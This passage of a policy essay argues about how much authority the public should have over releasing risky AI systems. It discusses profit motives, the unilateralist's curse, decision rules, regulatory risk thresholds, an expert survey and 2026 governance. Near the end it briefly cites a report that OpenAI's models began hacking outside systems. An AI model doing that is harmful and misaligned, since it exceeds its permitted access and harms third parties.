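The public's role could range from having the power to hold back a dangerous AI system to only advising the companies and officials who have that power.

### Lives and profits

The simplest argument for public authority is that people are entitled to set the terms on which others may endanger their lives. Giving each person a veto would block almost every technology, so a vote is the second-best solution.

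Another argument for giving public attitudes authority is that developers profit from a release, so they may accept more risk than the public would. Suppose a successful release is worth one extra year of life to a risk-neutral person with 40 years left. That person should accept at most a 2.4% chance of death (1 − 40/41). For an executive whose new wealth is worth ten extra years, the limit is 20% (1 − 40/50). A catastrophe would kill the executive, the ordinary person and everyone else who could sue, so the threat of lawsuits would not restrain the executive.

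Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), accepts that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and he wants the industry to slow down. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, and points out that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's listing. A developer with a conflict of interest may still judge the danger correctly, but outsiders have little way of knowing when it has, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to the company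 alone.

### One optimist can release for everyone

Even developers with no interest in profit would release technologies too often if each could act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several actors who all want to do what is best for everyone. Each estimates the overall value of an action, with some error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Because any one of them can take the action alone, it happens whenever the most optimistic estimate is positive.

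Suppose the true value of releasing an AI system is −1, so nobody should release it. Each lab's estimate has a normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A lab will wrongly judge the release beneficial if its error is above 1, which happens about 16% of the time. If *N* labs make independent estimates, the chance that at least one releases the system is 1 − 0.84^*N*.

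| Labs able to release | Chance of a harmful release |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

If five labs agreed to follow a majority vote among themselves, the chance of a harmful release would be about 3%, compared with 58% if each acted alone. But if any of the five could veto a release whose true value was +1, there would be a 58% chance that at least one would wrongly block it. The argument therefore supports deciding together but counts against giving everyone a veto.

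Real labs read the same research and run similar tests, so their errors are not independent. If they all made the same mistake, five labs would be no more dangerous than one, and a vote among them would not help. Labs can also correct for the problem on their own. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, under certain assumptions, a single lab should release if its estimate is above 0, but each of four labs should wait for an estimate above 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse is a problem for actors who fail to allow for it. A company in a commercial race has a reason not to allow for it, because waiting could let a competitor release first.

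*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* instead argues that people who act without society's approval usually do more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues consider Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most others with access to them would presumably have objected. But they suspect that people remember such successes better than the failures. Tolerating mavericks also makes more sense when society can survive their mistakes.

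A vote among the labs would exclude everyone who never built such a system because they thought it too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues mention this bias and the possibility of giving everyone affected a vote, but they do not settle who should take part.

The same problem arises when labs agree about the danger but differ in their attitudes to risk. In the earlier example of a launch that would extend everyone's remaining life from 40 years to 60, a risk-neutral lab would accept up to a 33% chance of death, and a lab with *r*(*p*) = *p*² only 18%. If either lab can launch alone, the 33% limit applies to everyone. Leaving the decision to competing labs in effect adopts the boldest attitude among them, which is the opposite of Buchak's cautious default.

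### Lives lost by waiting

Refusing a release can also lead to deaths. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. Bostrom's calculation gives deaths from delay the same weight as deaths from a launch. If that is right, a public that refuses a beneficial release is as responsible for the results as a developer that makes a harmful release.

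Most people think harming someone is worse than failing to help them. For example, a surgeon may not kill one patient to give organs to five others. Similarly, a developer who never builds a cure leaves sick people no worse off, while a dangerous release exposes healthy people to a new risk.

But a public that forbids a release is stopping someone else from helping, not just failing to help, and that can be as bad as doing harm. For example, someone who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns has done something terrible.

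Whether bathers may block a lifeguard from rescuing a drowning swimmer depends on how much the rescue would endanger them. If the lifeguard wants to drive a speedboat through the crowd, the bathers may block the way, even if the swimmer then drowns. If the boat would almost certainly miss everyone, blocking it seems wrong. So imposing a risk is harder to justify than withholding a benefit, but a large enough benefit can justify a small risk. For example, we let ambulances speed through towns although they occasionally kill pedestrians.

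Refusing a release may also do less harm than it seems to. A delay loses only the lives that the technology would have saved in the meantime. Some of the benefits may also be available without a release. For example, a company could sell a drug that its AI designed and keep the AI itself in the laboratory. This would not help if the AI were already dangerous there.

### Mistaken voters, minorities and rivals

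Majorities can be badly informed about AI. Having experts estimate the danger and asking the public how much danger is acceptable would partly solve this problem. Public ignorance is a weak reason to trust developers instead, because they make errors too. If each developer can release the technology alone, the one who most underestimates the danger may do so even when the others rightly hold back, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Public ignorance is a better reason not to let opinion polls decide, since support for a ban can fall from 63% to 21% when pollsters change the alternative offered. Voters who have had time to hear the evidence should give more stable answers, though they may still distrust the experts' estimates.

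Majorities can also impose heavy burdens on minorities. A vote against release could deny a cure to people who are dying, and a vote for it could expose cautious people to a risk they would never have accepted. Requiring a two-thirds majority for release would protect the cautious but make the sick less likely to get a cure, and requiring it for refusal would do the opposite. Release should probably require the larger majority, because imposing a risk needs a stronger justification than refusing a release. A government that refuses would still owe the sick a serious effort to find safer treatments.

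The hardest objection is that one country's refusal may not stop its rivals. Amodei argues that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Suppose a domestic release carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, but if the country refuses, there is a 60% chance that a less careful rival will release a similar system with a 4% risk. Refusing then carries a 2.4% risk, which is higher than the risk of releasing.

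That comparison assumes that releasing first removes the danger from the rival. If the rival would go ahead anyway, refusal is safer, because releasing would expose the country to both risks, or about 4.4% in total. Refusal would also be safer if it led to an agreement that cut the chance of a rival release to 20%, because the remaining risk would be 0.8%.

People who worry about rivals still disagree about what to do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants to slow it and coordinate with China on safety. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. He thinks making the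 risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China.

Voters can weigh the danger from rivals as well as a company can, so that danger is not a reason to exclude them from the decision. But national authority has limits, because if every country reasons that another will release the technology anyway, the most optimistic government decides for the world, just as the most optimistic lab would decide within a country.

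### One release under four arrangements

How much authority the public should have also depends on the form that authority takes. Imagine a country where everyone has 40 years left to live, and which is considering an AI system for medical research. The system has a 0.8% chance of killing them all at once, and otherwise it gives everyone six more months of life. The experts agree on these figures.

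Four arrangements are possible:

- **Public veto.** The government holds a referendum, and 55% vote against because they distrust the developer. They would vote the same way if the odds or the benefits were somewhat different.
- **Acceptable-risk threshold.** The public has already set a limit of 1% on the chance of such a disaster, and experts apply it.
- **Risk attitudes as a weight.** Officials do a cost-benefit analysis using the public's measured risk function, *r*(*p*) = *p*².
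- **Advice only.** Officials read the public's views but choose whatever gives the longest expected life.

The table also shows what happens if the benefit rises to two years, and if the risk then rises to 1.2%.

| Arrangement | 0.8% risk, six extra months | 0.8% risk, two extra years | 1.2% risk, two extra years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public veto | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Acceptable-risk threshold | Release | Release | Refuse |
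| Risk attitudes as a weight | Refuse | Release | Release |
| Advice only | Release | Release | Release |

With six extra months, people can expect 0.992 × 40.5 = 40.2 years of life, slightly more than the 40 they already have, so the officials who only take advice go ahead. The release is worth 0.992² × 40.5, or 39.9 years, when weighted by the public's caution, so it fails the cost-benefit analysis. With two extra years, the weighted value is 41.3 years at the lower risk and 41.0 at the higher one, so the release passes at either risk.

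The threshold gives the opposite answer to the weighted analysis in two of the three cases because it ignores benefits. It would allow a 0.8% risk however small the benefit. But it stops officials from using a large promised benefit to justify an ever larger risk. Only the veto lets distrust of the developer block a release, even an extremely safe one.

The officials' choice also depends on how they compare harming with failing to help. In the original case, the expected gain is about 1.6 times the expected loss. If the officials counted a year of life lost in the disaster as twice as bad as failing to provide a year, they would refuse to release the technology, even if the public were risk-neutral.

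A government could combine these arrangements by rejecting any release above the threshold and applying the weighted analysis to the rest. In this example, it would approve only the 0.8% risk with two extra years of life. That seems better than either method alone, because a release would have to be both safe enough and worth the risk. But people who object to the developer rather than the gamble would still have no way to refuse.

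### Limits for aircraft and reactors

Regulators in other industries already use risk thresholds. In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan compares AI with nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines. In all four, government agencies commonly weigh a technology's risks against its advantages and then set an acceptable level of risk, and developers have to show that their products meet that level.

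For large passenger aircraft, American and European regulators want any catastrophic system failure to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. They started from the accident record, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. System failures had caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them.

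The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its 1986 safety goals on the dangers people already face. Under these goals, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. Americans then had about a 5-in-10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the limit was about one in two million a year. A similar goal covers deaths from cancer.

British regulators generally regard a member of the public's yearly risk of death as intolerable above about 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below about 1 in a million. Between those limits, an operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

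These regulators based their limits on past accidents, ordinary dangers and their own judgement. They did not derive them from surveys of people's attitudes to risk or put them to a vote, although the American nuclear regulator did invite public comments. Their limits are much stricter than those in the expected-benefit models. A 1% risk is 20,000 times the American limit for accidental death near a nuclear plant.

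The comparison is imperfect because the nuclear limit is annual and covers the risk to individuals, not the risk of everyone dying at once. The potential benefits also differ, since nobody expects a reactor to double human lifespans. But a government that wanted a much looser limit for AI should at least have to explain why the benefits justify the difference.

### What experts want for AI

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how governments and companies should set limits for AI. The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

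| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set them | 1.08 |
| The people most affected should provide input | 1.04 |
| The public should provide input | 0.66 |
| Risk thresholds should reflect the risks people accept in everyday activities | −0.02 |
| A system above a risk threshold should never be deployed | 0.00 |

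The experts wanted more input from affected people than from the public, but the two groups are the same for a system that might kill everyone. They were neutral about basing limits on everyday risks, such as driving, but we can't infer from this what they would think of asking people directly about AI. They modestly supported using expert opinion, thresholds from other industries and cost-benefit analysis.

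Respondents worried most about who would apply the limits. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence the process averaged 1.54, and the concern that companies may downplay risks averaged 1.44. This is notable because some of the people invited worked at AI companies.

Schuett and colleagues also held a public consultation, but only 45 people took part. The organisers promoted it by email and LinkedIn, and at least three participants had also taken the expert survey. Eight people emphasised public consultation as a way to set thresholds, and 12 emphasised expert assessment. The consultation shows what people interested in AI policy think, but it shows very little about the views of the wider public.

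### A limit on something nobody can measure

The experts disagreed about a strict ban on systems above a risk threshold, mainly because nobody can estimate the risks reliably. One participant in the consultation wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

Suppose the public sets the limit on acceptable risk at 1%, and three assessors estimate the risk at 0.1%, 0.5% and 10%. The middle estimate is below the limit, but the average is 3.5%, which is above it. Whoever chooses how to combine the estimates therefore decides whether the release goes ahead, even though the public set the limit.

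Researchers can't learn the risk of a release from experience in time to inform the decision. To be 95% confident that the risk per release is below 1%, they would need to observe about 300 similar releases without a catastrophe. Aircraft engineers avoid this problem by testing components and calculating how their failures could combine, but nobody can yet divide a large AI model into parts with known failure rates.

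Even in established industries, such calculations can be too optimistic. American nuclear regulators aim for severe core damage no more than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. By 2011, the world's power reactors had operated for about 14,500 years in total, and at least five had suffered severe core damage, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one every 2,900 years of operation. The comparison is rough because the reactors varied greatly in design.

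Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that a very low risk estimate also depends on the reasoning behind it. Suppose a safety argument puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake and the real risk is 10%. The overall risk is then about 0.1%, or 1,000 times the stated figure. The physicists who studied whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere had a similar worry about their own reasoning.

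A threshold can still be useful if it comes with a burden of proof. When the evidence can't settle whether the risk is above or below 1%, the developer may release the technology if others must show that the risk is above 1%, but has to wait if it must show that the risk is below 1%. The public could choose this rule as well as the number, for example by requiring nine out of ten independent assessors to put the risk below the limit. The choice of rule would matter more than whether the limit is 1% or 2%.

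Researchers could also turn the limit into something they can test. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish risk thresholds from capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a system too dangerous. They find risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate, so they recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds and using risk thresholds to help set them. For example, a limit on the risk of a biological attack could become a rule against releasing a model that helps novices make a dangerous virus. The public could set the limit on risk, but experts would still have to judge which abilities would push the risk above it.

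The philosopher Jonathan Birch offers a way to involve the public without a numerical limit. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he discusses how to treat beings that might be able to feel, including crabs, some patients with brain injuries and perhaps future AI systems. Experts would identify the realistic possibilities, and panels of ordinary citizens would judge whether a proposed precaution is proportionate to the risk. Birch thinks this judgment depends on values, so scientific experts have no special authority to make it.

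Birch suggests that a panel ask whether a precaution is permissible in principle, adequate, no more than is reasonably necessary, and consistent with how society treats other risks. He did not design this process for AI releases, but it would suit them quite well. Experts could explain why their estimates range from 0.1% to 10%. The panel could then compare a two-year delay, a limited release and more outside testing without anyone having to agree on a single probability or calculate the public's *r*.

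The panel's judgement would still depend on which experts it heard and which precautions it could choose from. A developer could offer only weak precautions, or an opponent only a ban. The panel should therefore be able to call its own witnesses and propose other options. Birch's approach also leaves open what happens if a government rejects the panel's conclusions.

### Who decides in late 2026

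AI companies mostly decide when to release their models, under safety frameworks they wrote themselves. These frameworks describe capabilities that would require stronger safeguards or a pause, but rarely state a measurable limit on risk.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement at the White House that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu describes it as a formal version of industry self-regulation. Karpf had already objected to a similar proposal from Amodei, arguing that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

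The US government has some control over releases in practice. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. The Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in all but name.

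The European Commission has clearer legal powers. The Next Web reported that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Some American states have passed their own laws. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and similar duties take effect in New York in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws make it easier to see what companies are doing, but they do not require anyone to ask the public how much risk it accepts.

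Anthropic recently showed how much discretion a company has. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had delayed training its next model. In a passage of his essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei puts the delay at six weeks or more, from November to January. He says the company wanted better security and alignment than it had at the time, and that no incident prompted the decision.

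He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is a real commercial sacrifice, but it may add little safety. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Anthropic chose the standard, judged that the company had not met it, and will presumably decide when it has. Nobody outside the company could have required the delay on the public's behalf or can require the company to extend it. Even people who welcome the delay should find this worrying, because a different chief executive could have made the opposite choice.

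None of these arrangements lets the public decide on a particular release. Voters have some indirect influence through the officials and legislators they elect, but most of the people at risk cannot vote in the United States or the EU. Amodei proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI development. If Congress passed it, elected representatives would at least have some control over the pace.

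A say over release alone may also come too late. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. To prevent such dangers, the public would need a say before training or testing began. Anthropic did delay its model at that stage, but told the public only after deciding to.
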